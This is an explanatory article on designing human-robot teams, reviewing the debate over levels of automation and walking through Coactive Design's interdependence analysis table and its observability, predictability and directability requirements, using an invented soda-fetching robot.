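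Sheridan defended the original scale by saying that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He also criticised the US road-safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as unsuited to their context. In his commentary, he doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. If he is right, designers will have to build and compare versions whatever method they use, and poor guidance counts against levels only if another method can reduce the number of failed versions.

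Mica Endsley makes a more positive case for levels. In *From Here to Autonomy* she describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when needed as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable. The degree of machine control therefore matters to the people involved. In her slides for *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley also asks when the automation should operate and for which functions. Her approach is compatible with much of what Johnson and colleagues want, although she keeps the level as one of the basic design choices.

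Research on levels has also produced findings that a designer could use. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested a different ten-level scale, which specifies who monitors, generates options, selects one and carries it out. As long as the machine did not fail, people performed best when it carried out the chosen action. Performance was worse when person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone. The second finding is a caution for Coactive Design because it suggests that adding collaboration to a step can worsen performance.

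### Experience outside the laboratory

Jamieson and Skraaning were the harshest critics in the exchange. They based their objections on twenty years of simulator studies of complex industrial processes, and they cited two cases in which practitioners had tried levels and found them inadequate.

The stronger case comes from aviation. A working group that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2013 found that several airlines had begun with a rigid hierarchy of levels of automation for their pilots. After using it in training and in flight, some concluded that no such hierarchy existed. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. Those airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

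The other case is an anecdote from a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an intuitive scale can be hard to apply to a real engineering problem.

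Kaber had cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they were useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that SAE simplified its scheme by excluding automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in driving. They also list questions from their work on nuclear plants that levels did not help them answer. One was whether a crew should deal with many separate software agents or with one that represents them all. Another was whether a single operator should talk to the agent privately or everyone should hear the exchange.

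They do not endorse teamwork as a complete replacement. In their view, relying on any single idea, including teamwork or trust, would close off other possibilities for the designer. Coactive Design is somewhat open to this criticism because it treats interdependence as its central principle.

### Whether more automation has a predictable cost

The best evidence for levels would be a consistent relationship between how much a machine does and how well people perform. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for one in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by "degree of automation", which rises when automation covers a later stage or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, routine performance generally improved and workload fell, though less strongly. But people tended to have a poorer grasp of what was happening, known as situation awareness, and to perform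 worse after the automation failed. These declines were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

This result addresses part of the complaint about guidance. Before building anything, a designer who plans to let a machine choose actions would have reason to expect better routine work and more trouble after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 studies included non-students. They took the results of those four studies and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear-plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The figures below are rank correlations with the degree of automation. A value of 1 means the measure rose with each increase in automation, a negative value means it tended to fall, and a dash means they report no result.

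| Participants | Routine performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military personnel in a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel outside their own field | −0.816 | – | 0 |
| Nuclear-plant operators | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the pilots showed the expected gain in routine performance. No group showed the expected loss of awareness, and the nuclear operators became more aware as their procedures became more automated. That increase was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30 (a measure of how much of the variation is associated with the level of automation).

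These five studies are too few to show that the trade-off disappears in complex work. A zero means that a study did not detect a reliable difference, which can happen when a real difference exists but the sample is small. Only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for performance after people returned to manual control, so the table provides very little evidence on the most worrying part of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method, which they copied from the meta-analysis for comparison.

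The two sides continued the argument in the journal *Human Factors* in 2020. Jamieson and Skraaning cited their nuclear experiment as evidence that the trade-off does not occur in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because of the kind of automation it used, its lack of a measure of routine performance and the way it assessed awareness. The meta-analysis therefore remains a reasonable guide for simple tasks that people can learn in a few hours. For expert work in complex settings, neither side has enough data to settle the question.

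### Which objections apply to every scale

Some of the 2011 objections apply mainly to the short list. The 1978 table already included the human's part and a warning in its title about the scope of the levels. The four-stage version separates reasoning from action. A designer can also avoid most of the objection about context by assigning levels to each function in a particular situation rather than to a whole machine. The designer could also add the missing stop command.

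The objection about order applies to any scheme that ranks different arrangements on a single scale. Using several scales reduces the problem, since a machine can then be high on analysis and low on action, but someone must still decide which of two arrangements is higher on each scale. Christopher Miller's *The Risks of Discretization*, part of the 2018 exchange, is about the information that even good schemes lose when they divide the possibilities into levels.

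The objection about teamwork applies to any scale of who does what, however detailed. For example, two delivery robots that act on their own and report afterwards are both at level 7, but they can give different support to the people around them. One might report only that it has finished. The other might add where it left the parcel and that the lift is out of order, so a colleague can find the parcel and plan another route. A designer could add a separate scale for the quality of reports, but would first have to work out what the colleague needs to know.

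The complaint about guidance is weaker. It applies to a level used alone, but experiments such as those in the meta-analysis can support predictions about levels, at least for simple work. Other designers have used questions instead of ranks. *Beyond Levels of Automation* offers a set of questions, drawn from building planning systems for military airlift, to help designers specify an automated aid's software and interface.

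Engineers have continued to use levels despite the criticism. Ruscio and colleagues, who describe a framework developed at Airbus, distinguish schemes with one dimension from those in which the designer first chooses a stage of the task and then how much to automate it. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises the usual definition of robot autonomy, operation without continuous human supervision, as relatively narrow.

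The same idea has returned in work on AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks for a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, much as Bradshaw separated self-directedness from self-sufficiency. But a designer who makes the user an approver still has to work out what that user must see to judge whether to approve an action.

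## Building the interdependence analysis table

The interdependence analysis (IA) table covers each step of the work and everyone who could take part in it, whereas a level of autonomy describes a machine as a whole. A designer fills in the table before choosing any displays or commands, in what Johnson and colleagues call the identification process. The designer first needs a breakdown of the task, a list of the team's members and their abilities, and a description of the conditions they will work in.

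### Setting out the rows and columns

The columns on the left break the task into subtasks. Johnson and colleagues ask for an "appropriate level of granularity" but give no rule for finding it. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) offer a usable rule in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, a Delft extension of the method co-written by one of its original developers. They advise dividing a task until it is clear what it would mean for the person to do it alone, the machine to do it alone, and both to do it together.

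The next column lists the capacities that each subtask requires, including sensing, perceiving, deciding and acting. A subtask may need several capacities, and giving each one its own row helps because a partner can often supply one but not the rest. For example, a robot might be able to grip a coffee mug but need help to recognise it.

The remaining columns show the team role alternatives, which are the possible ways of dividing the roles. Each alternative is a set of columns, with the performer first and the supporting team members after it. The designer creates another alternative by making a different team member the performer. A table for one person and one robot therefore has four such columns, two for the robot performing with the person's support and two for the person performing with the robot's support. The headings can name individuals, categories of people or roles such as "operator".

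### Colouring the cells

The designer colours every cell in these columns. The same four colours have different meanings for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
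| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the performer's colours with four robots. A robot that can find its way around an office without assistance is green for that task, and one that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow for recognising it. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds is orange for heavier loads, and one with no means of opening a door is red for that task.

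In the supporter's column, a person who helps the robot recognise mugs is marked yellow, and a partner who takes part of an excessive load is marked orange. A robot is marked green if it works out the shortest route faster than a person can, because the person would have found a way eventually. Red means the performer has to work alone.

The supporter's colours do not run from good to bad. Orange marks the help that matters most, and a red cell is not a problem when the performer needs no help. Because these colours describe what the help would achieve, a supporter's colour can change when only the performer has changed. If engineers made the robot's mug recognition perfect, the person's help would no longer improve its reliability, so the person's yellow cell would be wrong even though the person recognised mugs as well as before.

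### A table for the soda robot

Johnson and colleagues used the example of a robot that fetches a can of soda only to explain capacity. The table below is an invented illustration that applies their method to that robot. The robot's owner stays at her desk with a tablet, which shows the robot's camera view and lets her send the robot short instructions. She cannot steer the robot or move its arm.

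As before, the robot completes 99 drives in 100 without help and picks the correct can six times in ten. It also grips a can securely nine times in ten and always manages to open the refrigerator.

| Step | Required capacity | Robot performs | Owner supports | Owner performs | Robot supports | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a drink | Know what the owner wants | Orange | Orange | Green | Green | 3 |
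| Drive there and back | Find the way and avoid obstacles | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red | 2 |
| Open the refrigerator | Grip and pull the handle | Green | Red | Red | Red | 1 |
| Pick out the can | Tell one can from another | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green | 4 |
| Grasp the can | Reach it and hold it securely | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red | 2 |

The robot is rated orange for choosing a drink because it has a record of what the refrigerator contains but needs her to tell it what she wants today. If she makes the choice herself, the robot can save her time by listing what is in stock.

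During the drive, the operator can tell the robot which way to go around a chair. When the robot reaches for a can, she can warn it that it has chosen the wrong one, or she can select the can herself by tapping it on the screen. The robot can help her find the right one sooner by outlining the cans within its reach. If she sees the can slipping from the robot's grip, she can tell it to try again.

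### Reading the pattern

Johnson and colleagues give three guidelines for finding interdependence relationships in a finished table:

- Look for a team member who lacks a capacity and another who can provide it.
- Look for a team member who is less than fully reliable and another who can make up for it.
- Look for capacities that overlap, since these give the parties optional ways to help each other.

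The first guideline applies to the choice of drink, where an orange performer has an orange supporter. The robot needs the owner's help whenever it is the performer, so the design must give her some way to state her preference. The second applies to driving, identifying the can and grasping it, where both performer and supporter are yellow. The robot could attempt all three alone, but the owner could prevent some of its failures.

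The robot and its owner can both pick out a can, so the third guideline applies to that step too. The designer could leave the job to either of them, or let the robot try first and the owner correct it. When both parties can do a step but neither is fully reliable, Johnson and colleagues often found it useful to support both approaches, so that one party could try if the other failed.

Reading down the robot's performer column also shows that the robot cannot do the whole job alone, because a cell is orange. Reading across the row for the refrigerator door shows a different problem. The robot is the only possible performer and nobody can help it, so if it fails there, the can is not delivered. Johnson and colleagues faced a similar step in a simulated competition, where a half-second communication delay meant the operator could do little to help the robot balance. They therefore put a lot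 of effort into making the walking software reliable.

The colours show only which relationships are available. The designer chooses which of them to support and derives the requirements for observability, predictability and directability from those chosen.

### Counting the ways through the table

The last column of the example counts the options at each step. Each option is one performer working alone or with help. A green or yellow performer can work alone or with help if the supporter is not red, which gives two options. An orange performer can work only with help, and a red performer adds no option. Picking out the can therefore has four options: the robot alone, the robot with the owner's help, the owner alone, and the owner with the robot's help.

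If the choice made at one step does not affect the choices at the others, the number of ways through the whole task is the product of the options:

3 × 2 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 48

Removing an option eliminates more paths when there are fewer alternatives. If the designer removes one of the four ways to pick out a can, 36 of the 48 paths remain. If the owner can no longer help with driving, 24 remain. Removing the only way to open the refrigerator leaves no paths.

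The designer can also calculate what a mechanism contributes by counting the paths that remain without it. If the camera picture stops reaching the tablet, the owner can still choose a drink, but she can no longer help the robot to get past an obstacle, identify a can or hold it. Driving, picking and grasping are left with one option each, so the total falls from 48 paths to 3. A high path count therefore does not by itself show that a system is robust, because options at different steps may rely on the same mechanism and fail together.

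The paths also differ in how often they succeed. If the robot knows which drink to fetch and its failures at different steps are unrelated, it succeeds alone in about 53 per cent of attempts (0.99 × 0.6 × 0.9). If the owner picks out the can and never makes a mistake, the success rate rises to 89 per cent. If she only helps with driving, and her help prevents every failed drive, it rises to 54 per cent. Letting her pick out the can therefore raises the success rate far more than letting her help with driving, although removing either option would leave 24 paths.

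An option that is rarely the best can still be a useful fallback, but only if somebody notices that the first attempt has failed in time to recover. The owner can correct the robot's choice of can, but that helps little if she doesn't see the can until it arrives at her desk.

### How the table differs from task analysis

The left side of an IA table is a conventional hierarchical task analysis, which divides a complex task into smaller ones. Cognitive task analysis adds the knowledge and reasoning people need to do the work. Goal-directed task analysis, a type of cognitive task analysis developed by Endsley and colleagues, adds what they need to be aware of. Johnson and colleagues took their column of required capacities from these methods and broadened it from information to include physical skills and actions.

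For the soda robot, a hierarchical analysis would produce the five steps. A cognitive analysis might add that telling two cans apart depends on the label's colour and printed name. A goal-directed analysis of the owner's part might show that she needs to know where the robot is and what it is holding. A designer who already has such an analysis can copy much of it into the IA table.

The IA table adds the other participants. It shows how well each could do a step and how each could help, even when the performer does not strictly need help. It also shows the effect of exchanging their roles. Another reason Johnson and colleagues gave for going beyond task analysis is that interdependence can arise from sources other than the task. For example, the owner's wish to know when her drink will arrive comes from her plans for the afternoon, not from any step in fetching a can.

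The supporter columns are the clearest difference between the table and older methods. Without them, the table would only list who can do each step, which is a form of function allocation. The example would then have only two paths, one where the robot picks out the can and one where the owner does. The other 46 paths all involve one party helping the other.

The table also omits information that a designer needs, such as time and workload. It therefore does not show that an owner who helps at every step may as well fetch the drink herself. When Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried out their extended version, participants wanted to know the consequences of assigning a job to one party or the other. The researchers had considered a separate table for information such as workload and total time, but an early trial showed that these figures would be very hard to obtain for real situations.

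The original colours also leave out permission. They describe only capacity, so a kitchen robot that can chop vegetables but is not allowed to hold a knife would be green for chopping. In their analysis of trust, Centeio Jorge and colleagues address this with separate columns for willingness and for outside factors such as rules.

### Later versions of the table

In 2014 the colours mainly helped the designer find relationships between the parties. The developers later put more emphasis on the paths. In *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a table for a robot crossing rough terrain shows the viable workflows as well as the possible relationships between robot and operator. The paper presents the table as a way to understand how the parties' roles in common ground change when the team switches strategy during the work, which a static list of roles could not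 show.

In later slides, Johnson and colleagues list ten benefits of the analysis. Several repeat the 2014 comparison with task analysis, such as the ability to model several teammates and optional help. Beyond that comparison, they say the analysis aids flexibility by identifying alternative ways to do the same task, aids resilience by helping the designer understand risk, and maps to implementation. The soda example supports the claim about flexibility, because the table shows the alternatives directly. The colours alone do not support the claim about resilience, because the table does not show how often each failure occurs, how serious its consequences are or which options fail together.

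Other engineers have changed the format further. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the analysis to a robot approaching a task and opening a door. Its charts use arrows to show dependencies and the flow of information, which makes it easier to trace how a weak component affects the steps that rely on it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis on robots that walk and handle objects, still describes interdependence analysis charts as the way to document relationships between a robot and its operators.

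The 2023 charts use the four colours as a single scale from "sufficient" to "not functional". Green means a component generally works well, and yellow means it is less than 100 per cent reliable or capable. Orange means its shortcomings cause problems for whatever depends on it, and red means it is missing or never works. This code suits finding parts that need repair, but it conflicts with the original one. A helper whose contribution is essential and always succeeds would be orange in the 2014 supporter column but green in a 2023 chart. A designer reading an IA table therefore has to check which code it uses.

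### Choosing the size of the steps

If the steps are too large, a single colour hides differences between their parts. If the designer of the soda robot had combined picking out the can and grasping it into one step called "get the can", the robot would still be yellow, but the owner would no longer be green as a performer, since she cannot work the arm. The table would not show that she could do the part the robot is worst at.

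Steps can also be too small. Dividing the drive into twenty movements would add many rows with the same colours and multiply the number of paths without giving the team any new ability. Path counts are therefore only useful for comparing versions of a table with the same steps.

When Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested their extended table with two firefighters and three researchers, unclear steps caused much of the difficulty. The group considered a robot that searches a burning building, either by itself or under remote control. They disagreed about who performs a movement when a firefighter steers the robot. One participant called this joint work, while another thought the human was only supporting the robot. During the exercise, 23 remarks concerned role definitions and 11 concerned subtask definitions.

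The researchers attributed the dispute mainly to imprecision about the task. They suggested splitting "movement" into deciding where to go next and physically changing position. Either party can make the decision, but only the robot can change its position. The soda example has a similar problem. The owner is green for picking out the can, but she sees it only through the robot's camera, so one could argue that the robot's support is required and should be orange. The designer can avoid this problem by treating the camera and tablet as equipment that both parties already have throughout the table.

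### Keeping the assessments current

A table describes the team in one set of conditions at one point in development. Johnson and colleagues say it has to evolve with the design. Their own table for picking up a hose rated the operator as able to see the hose only because they had already built a video interface. Likewise, the soda robot's owner would be rated red for picking out a can before she had the tablet.

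Conditions can change much faster than a design. When the corridor lights fail, the robot's colour for driving may suddenly drop from yellow to red. Three of the five participants in the firefighting group saw this dependence on context as a drawback, and one would not have used the table in rapidly changing situations. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest writing the context into the step, for example by listing "holding a knife when a human is around" as a separate task. This keeps each assessment valid for longer, but it adds rows, and somebody still has to recognise which row applies.

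### Agreeing on the colours

If yellow means less than perfect reliability, almost no real robot is green for any task, and a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 gets the same colour as one that succeeds six times in ten. In practice, a designer has to set a threshold between green and yellow, which should depend on how serious a failure would be. Bringing the wrong can once in a hundred tries hardly matters in an office, but a robot that delivers medicines would need to be much more reliable.

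Yellow and orange can also be hard to separate. In the 2014 code, orange is only for a performer with too little capacity, such as a robot facing a load above its limit. In the 2023 code, poor enough reliability can also count as orange. The soda robot, with six correct cans in ten, would be yellow under the 2014 code but could be orange under the 2023 code. Writing the measured rate or the reason for the colour in each cell would let a second designer check the judgement.

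No published study appears to have tested whether designers who work separately on the same task produce the same IA table. Centeio Jorge and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, but it measures agreement between two people sorting the participants' remarks into themes, not agreement on the table's cells. One member of their group was pleased that everyone agreed on the final result after much discussion. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate analysts, because people who fill in a table together can persuade each other.

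### How long a table takes

The work grows quickly with the size of the team. If every member can perform and all the others can support, a team of *n* members needs *n*² coloured cells for each row. The five rows of the soda example have 20 cells for two parties, 45 for three and 125 for five. The number of possible options rises even faster, because a performer can work with any combination of supporters, giving at most 4 options per step for two parties, 12 for three and 80 for five. A designer can keep the table manageable by grouping people with the same abilities under one role and leaving out alternatives that nobody would use.

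No one seems to have measured how long the original table takes to complete. The closest evidence comes from a trial at Delft of the first version of the extended table, which had 24 cells per task. The four researchers who tried it, in two pairs, found it quite overwhelming and criticised its colours. Centeio Jorge and colleagues then cut it to nine cells per task and replaced the colours with ticks and crosses.

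After an introduction and a worked example, the firefighting group had 20 minutes to fill in this shorter version for four subtasks, or 36 cells. The 20 minutes was a time limit, so it does not show how long the task takes, and a tick is quicker to enter than one of four colours. Two participants found ticks and crosses too coarse and wanted to give more detail. The researchers suggested that a guided conversation could replace cell-by-cell entry, which would reduce the effort while keeping the detail.

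## Deriving requirements for observability, predictability and directability

For every relationship that a designer chooses to support, each party needs certain abilities, which Johnson and colleagues group under observability, predictability and directability (OPD). For example, if the soda robot's owner is to stop it from taking the wrong can, she has to see which can it is reaching for, know that a grasp is coming while there is still time to object, and have some way to call it off. If any of these is missing, she cannot give the help that the table shows as possible.

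### Two sides to each property

Because interdependence relationships are complementary, each property has two sides.

Observability means that each team member makes its relevant status visible to the others, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It also means that each member can notice and interpret the others' signals. The soda robot's owner can observe it through the camera picture on her tablet, but the robot cannot observe her, so it cannot detect whether she has put the tablet down.

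A party is predictable if the others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. In return, it has to take their actions into account. The parties can achieve this through a prior agreement or some model of each other. The model can be as simple as a symbol on a display that an operator has been trained to interpret.

Directability means being able to influence what others do and to be influenced by them. It covers orders and role assignments, but also suggestions, guidance and any information likely to change somebody's behaviour. A robot that warns its owner of a spill in the corridor is therefore directing her as well as making its knowledge observable. One message can thus meet requirements under two of the properties.

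Johnson and colleagues find a failure of each property in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007), a field study of a science team that worked with a remote exploration robot in a desert. Observability failed because the scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands and therefore lacked the context to work out what had caused a problem. They also wondered why the robot had made certain decisions, which Johnson and colleagues count as a failure of predictability. Directability was missing because only the robot could perform certain actions, and the scientists had no authority over it in those situations.

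Stubbs and colleagues used different terms and analysed the difficulties as problems of common ground. Their observations cannot show how much better the scientists would have done with a fuller view of the robot or more control over it.

A later experiment comes closer to answering that question. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) gave people a stand-in for the robot that commented on their plans before the robot carried them out. People with the stand-in performed an exploration task better and more efficiently, and understood the robot's abilities more accurately. The comments mainly improved predictability, since users learned in advance how the robot would cope with a plan. But the comments could also prompt users to change the plan, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of predictability.

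### From collaborative control to the coactive system model

Johnson and colleagues developed their model of a human-machine team from Fong's collaborative control, in which a robot can consult a person while it works. Fong's diagram shows perception and cognition as separate parts of the robot, and a person can "close the loop" on either one by making the decision for the robot. Because the parts are separate, the diagram can show whether the person is helping the robot recognise a rock or decide whether to drive over it.

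In *Collaborative Control*, Fong (1999) gave the person the role of making up for the robot's weaknesses. He treated the human as "an imprecise, limited source of information, planning and capability", much like the robot's other noisy modules. Johnson and colleagues instead treat the person as a full actor who can sense and act on the world directly as well as through the robot. The machine can also help with the person's perception or decisions.

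The coactive system model allows help with any internal process, including sensing and acting. People often help each other in this way. Telling a friend that you saw the book they want in a local shop helps with sensing, and holding a door open for someone helps with acting. Help with one process can also affect another, as when someone tells a robot that a corridor is blocked and the robot changes its plan.

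The largest change is an interface between the parties that contains the OPD requirements. This interface is a boundary between two systems, which may include a screen, and it separates teamwork from the way each party does its own tasks. The diagram illustrates this by connecting a robot that senses, plans and acts to a human described by beliefs, desires and intentions. Their internal workings can be entirely different as long as each can support the other across the boundary.

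A designer could therefore replace the soda robot's route planner without changing what the owner needs to know about its route. The new planner would still have to supply that information in a form she could use. This is why *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* treats the requirements as shaping the robot's autonomous capabilities as well as its user interface.

The system in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur) took some account of the person by giving each type of user a profile with values for accuracy, expertise and the interval between questions. A novice scored 30 for both accuracy and expertise, a scientist 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and an expert 100 for both. The robot could use the profile to decide whether to ask a question and how much to trust the answer. The profile did not cover what the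 person was trying to do or where they might need help, so the robot could not use it to help them.

### Working through Fong's obstacle

Suppose a robot's range sensors give conflicting readings about whether something is in its path. Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe three conventional responses in *Robot as Partner*. The robot can wait for the path to clear, which may never happen; look for a way round, which may waste time and power; or drive on and risk damage. Collaborative control also lets the robot ask a person.

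Johnson and colleagues put this case in a small interdependence analysis table. The robot can avoid obstacles but is not fully reliable at judging whether it can drive through one, so it is yellow as the performer. A person can make that judgement more reliable, so the person is yellow as the supporter. The designer decides to support the person's help and then asks what that help depends on.

The person must see an obstacle to judge it, which creates an observability requirement. The judgement is useful only if it can change the robot's behaviour, so there is also a directability requirement. Johnson and colleagues treat the predictability requirement as implied, since the robot must notify the person that it needs help before it proceeds. Otherwise, the person would have to watch the whole drive in case a difficult obstacle appeared.

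| Property | Requirement | Fong's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The person can see the obstacle | The robot sends a camera image to a handheld computer |
| Predictability | The robot asks for help before it proceeds | A question appears whenever the robot is unsure about an obstacle |
| Directability | The person's judgement changes what the robot does | The person answers yes or no, and the robot acts on the answer |

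In one test, Fong and colleagues placed a cardboard cat in the robot's path in an office. The robot detected an obstacle with its sonar, stopped, and sent the operator a picture with the question "Can I drive through?" It continued when the operator answered yes. They also tried collaborative control in two other situations, searching for rocks and operating two robots at once. They report that the robot performed better with help in all three, but they give no measurements.

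The three requirements cover what the person needs from the robot and how the person's answer reaches it. The two-sided definitions suggest that the designer should also ask what the robot needs to know about the person. In Fong's system, the person indicated when they were free to answer, and the software then presented the most urgent question, discarding any that had expired. Each question also had a minimum accuracy and expertise. The question about driving through an obstacle required 50 for both, so a scientist would qualify but a novice would not.

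These features let the robot observe whether the person is available and give it some basis for predicting when an answer will come and how good it will be. A robot designed to meet only the three requirements in the table could keep waiting for an operator who has left.

### How much is enough

Johnson and colleagues advise against showing people everything and letting them control everything, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen relationships, and they ask what information the parties need to share, who needs it and when it is relevant.

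In a user study by Fong and colleagues, participants explored a cluttered environment with a robot and helped it stay safe by answering its questions. They found questions without enough detail hard to answer, which is a sign of too little observability. They could also grow tired of answering, which was the main reason experts were generally less satisfied than novices, although experts said the questions kept them involved. Novices said the dialogue helped them significantly to understand the robot's problems. The right number of questions therefore depends on the person as well as the task.

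Johnson and colleagues' only measure of sufficiency is whether a mechanism meets its requirements. Their derivation also suggests a simple check, which is to trace every display, message and control back to a relationship in the table. If a relationship has no supporting mechanism, the design provides too little, and if a mechanism supports no relationship, the designer should consider removing it. A constant display of the soda robot's battery voltage would probably fail this check. A warning that the robot does not have enough charge to return would pass, because the owner could then fetch the drink herself.

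Designers have to watch people use the system to find out whether messages come too often or too late, because tracing mechanisms on paper does not reveal this. If people keep guessing what the robot is doing, or learn of a fault only when they can no longer prevent its effects, they need more information or need it sooner. If they dismiss messages unread or answer questions without looking at the picture, they are probably getting too many. People can also have too much control. For example, a robot that accepts new instructions at every moment of a grasp might drop a can because its owner touched the screen by accident.

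### Predictable and legible motion

Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" to cover both predictability and legibility, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects, and legible if the observer can infer the robot's intention from it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the distinction but combine the two for simplicity.

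Dragan and colleagues model both inferences by assuming that people expect a robot to act efficiently, which the model represents as motion that minimises a cost function. An observer who knows the robot's goal expects the most efficient motion towards it, and an observer who does not know the goal can infer it by asking which goal would make the motion so far look efficient.

An invented example, in which the shortest path is the best, shows how the two can conflict. Two cans stand 20 cm apart on a shelf, and the soda robot's hand starts 60 cm in front of the midpoint between them. The robot reaches straight for its target, the can on the right. Halfway there, the hand could still switch to the left can, and its whole path would be only about 3 cm longer than a direct reach to that can, so the owner cannot yet be sure which one the robot is reaching for.

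Suppose the hand swings out so that halfway through the reach it is 10 cm further to the right. The path to the right can is then about 3 cm longer than a direct reach, while a path to the left can would be about 12 cm longer. The difference between these detours has grown from 3 cm to about 9 cm, so the owner can recognise the goal sooner. The curved reach is therefore more legible than the straight one, but less predictable.

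Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can conflict. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) then tested an algorithm that departs from the expected motion, up to a limit, to convey the robot's intention. Legibility rose significantly within the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and novice users were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended. This limit supports the case for sufficient OPD.

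The difference between legible and predictable motion also matters when people work with the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues compared both with functional motion, which a robot plans only to reach its goal and avoid collisions. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the task less efficient and gave participants a worse impression of the collaboration. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) concluded that both predictability and legibility can improve task performance. Planning motion with the observer in mind therefore seems worthwhile even when a designer is unsure which property matters more.

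An OPD requirement should specify what the partner has to infer and by when, which depends on what the partner already knows. If the owner has selected a can on her tablet, the robot can reach straight for it, as she expects. If the robot has selected the can, she needs to recognise its choice early enough to stop it. Requiring only that the motion be predictable would lead to the straight reach in both cases.

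### Whether three properties are enough

Johnson and colleagues cite a similar set from Katia Sycara and Gita Sukthankar, who in 2006 listed team knowledge, mutual predictability and directability as important facets of human-agent interaction. *Interdependence as a Framework* goes further and calls observability, predictability and directability "foundational" to deciding what information people and robots need to share. It cites the group's work with drones and in the DARPA Robotics Challenge as validation. That work may show that designers can use the three properties, but it does not show that the three are sufficient.

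*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez et al., 2018), published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives a longer list. It sorts recommendations from a review of the research literature into ten themes, three of which are observability, predictability and directability. The table lists the other seven, and its last column is a judgement about where each would fit in Coactive Design.

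| Theme | What it involves | Closest place in Coactive Design |
|---|---|---|
| Directing attention | Alerting people to important changes in time to act | Observability and directability |
| Calibrated trust | Showing people when they can rely on the machine | Observability and predictability |
| Common ground | Keeping goals, assumptions and a picture of the situation shared | The result of all three properties |
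| Exploring the solution space | Generating different options and letting people compare them | Capacity, supported by all three properties |
| Adaptability | Having several ways to respond to the unexpected | Capacity and team role alternatives |
| Information presentation | Making information easy to understand | Choice of mechanisms |
| Design process | Involving users in the design | The method itself |

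Explanation is part of observability or predictability, not a separate theme. McDermott and colleagues include explanations of a machine's errors under observability, and they describe predictability as forward-looking observability. Johnson and colleagues treated the desert scientists' questions about the robot's decisions as a matter of predictability. Either classification can work, because an explanation of a past decision also helps people anticipate the next one. If the soda robot explains that it took a long route because a door was locked, its owner can unlock the door now or allow for the delay next time. The designer has to know how the owner will use the explanation in order to decide what it should contain.

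The MITRE guide also defines directability more narrowly, as people's ability to redirect, stop or override the machine. It classes the machine's influence on people as directing attention. The guide bases this on the principle that humans are ultimately accountable for how the system performs. The two-way definition in Coactive Design does not specify who prevails when the parties try to direct each other, so the designer has to add a rule about authority.

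Adaptability is the clearest example of what OPD cannot provide. The soda robot could show its state, behave as expected and accept every instruction, but a broken refrigerator handle would still stop it because it has only one way to open the door. Coactive Design addresses this through the alternatives in the table. OPD describes what the parties need to use those alternatives together, so it is not a complete checklist for a system.

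The two approaches also produce requirements differently. McDermott and colleagues start with general statements, such as that automation shall behave as its operator expects under all circumstances, and advise engineers to tailor the list to their system by interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. In Coactive Design, each requirement comes from a relationship the designer has chosen to support, so the designer has a specific reason for it and a way to judge how much support is enough. But if the designer overlooks a relationship, the method produces no requirement for it. A general list such as MITRE's can help catch these omissions once the first set of requirements is complete.

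## Choosing mechanisms and checking each change: the hose task

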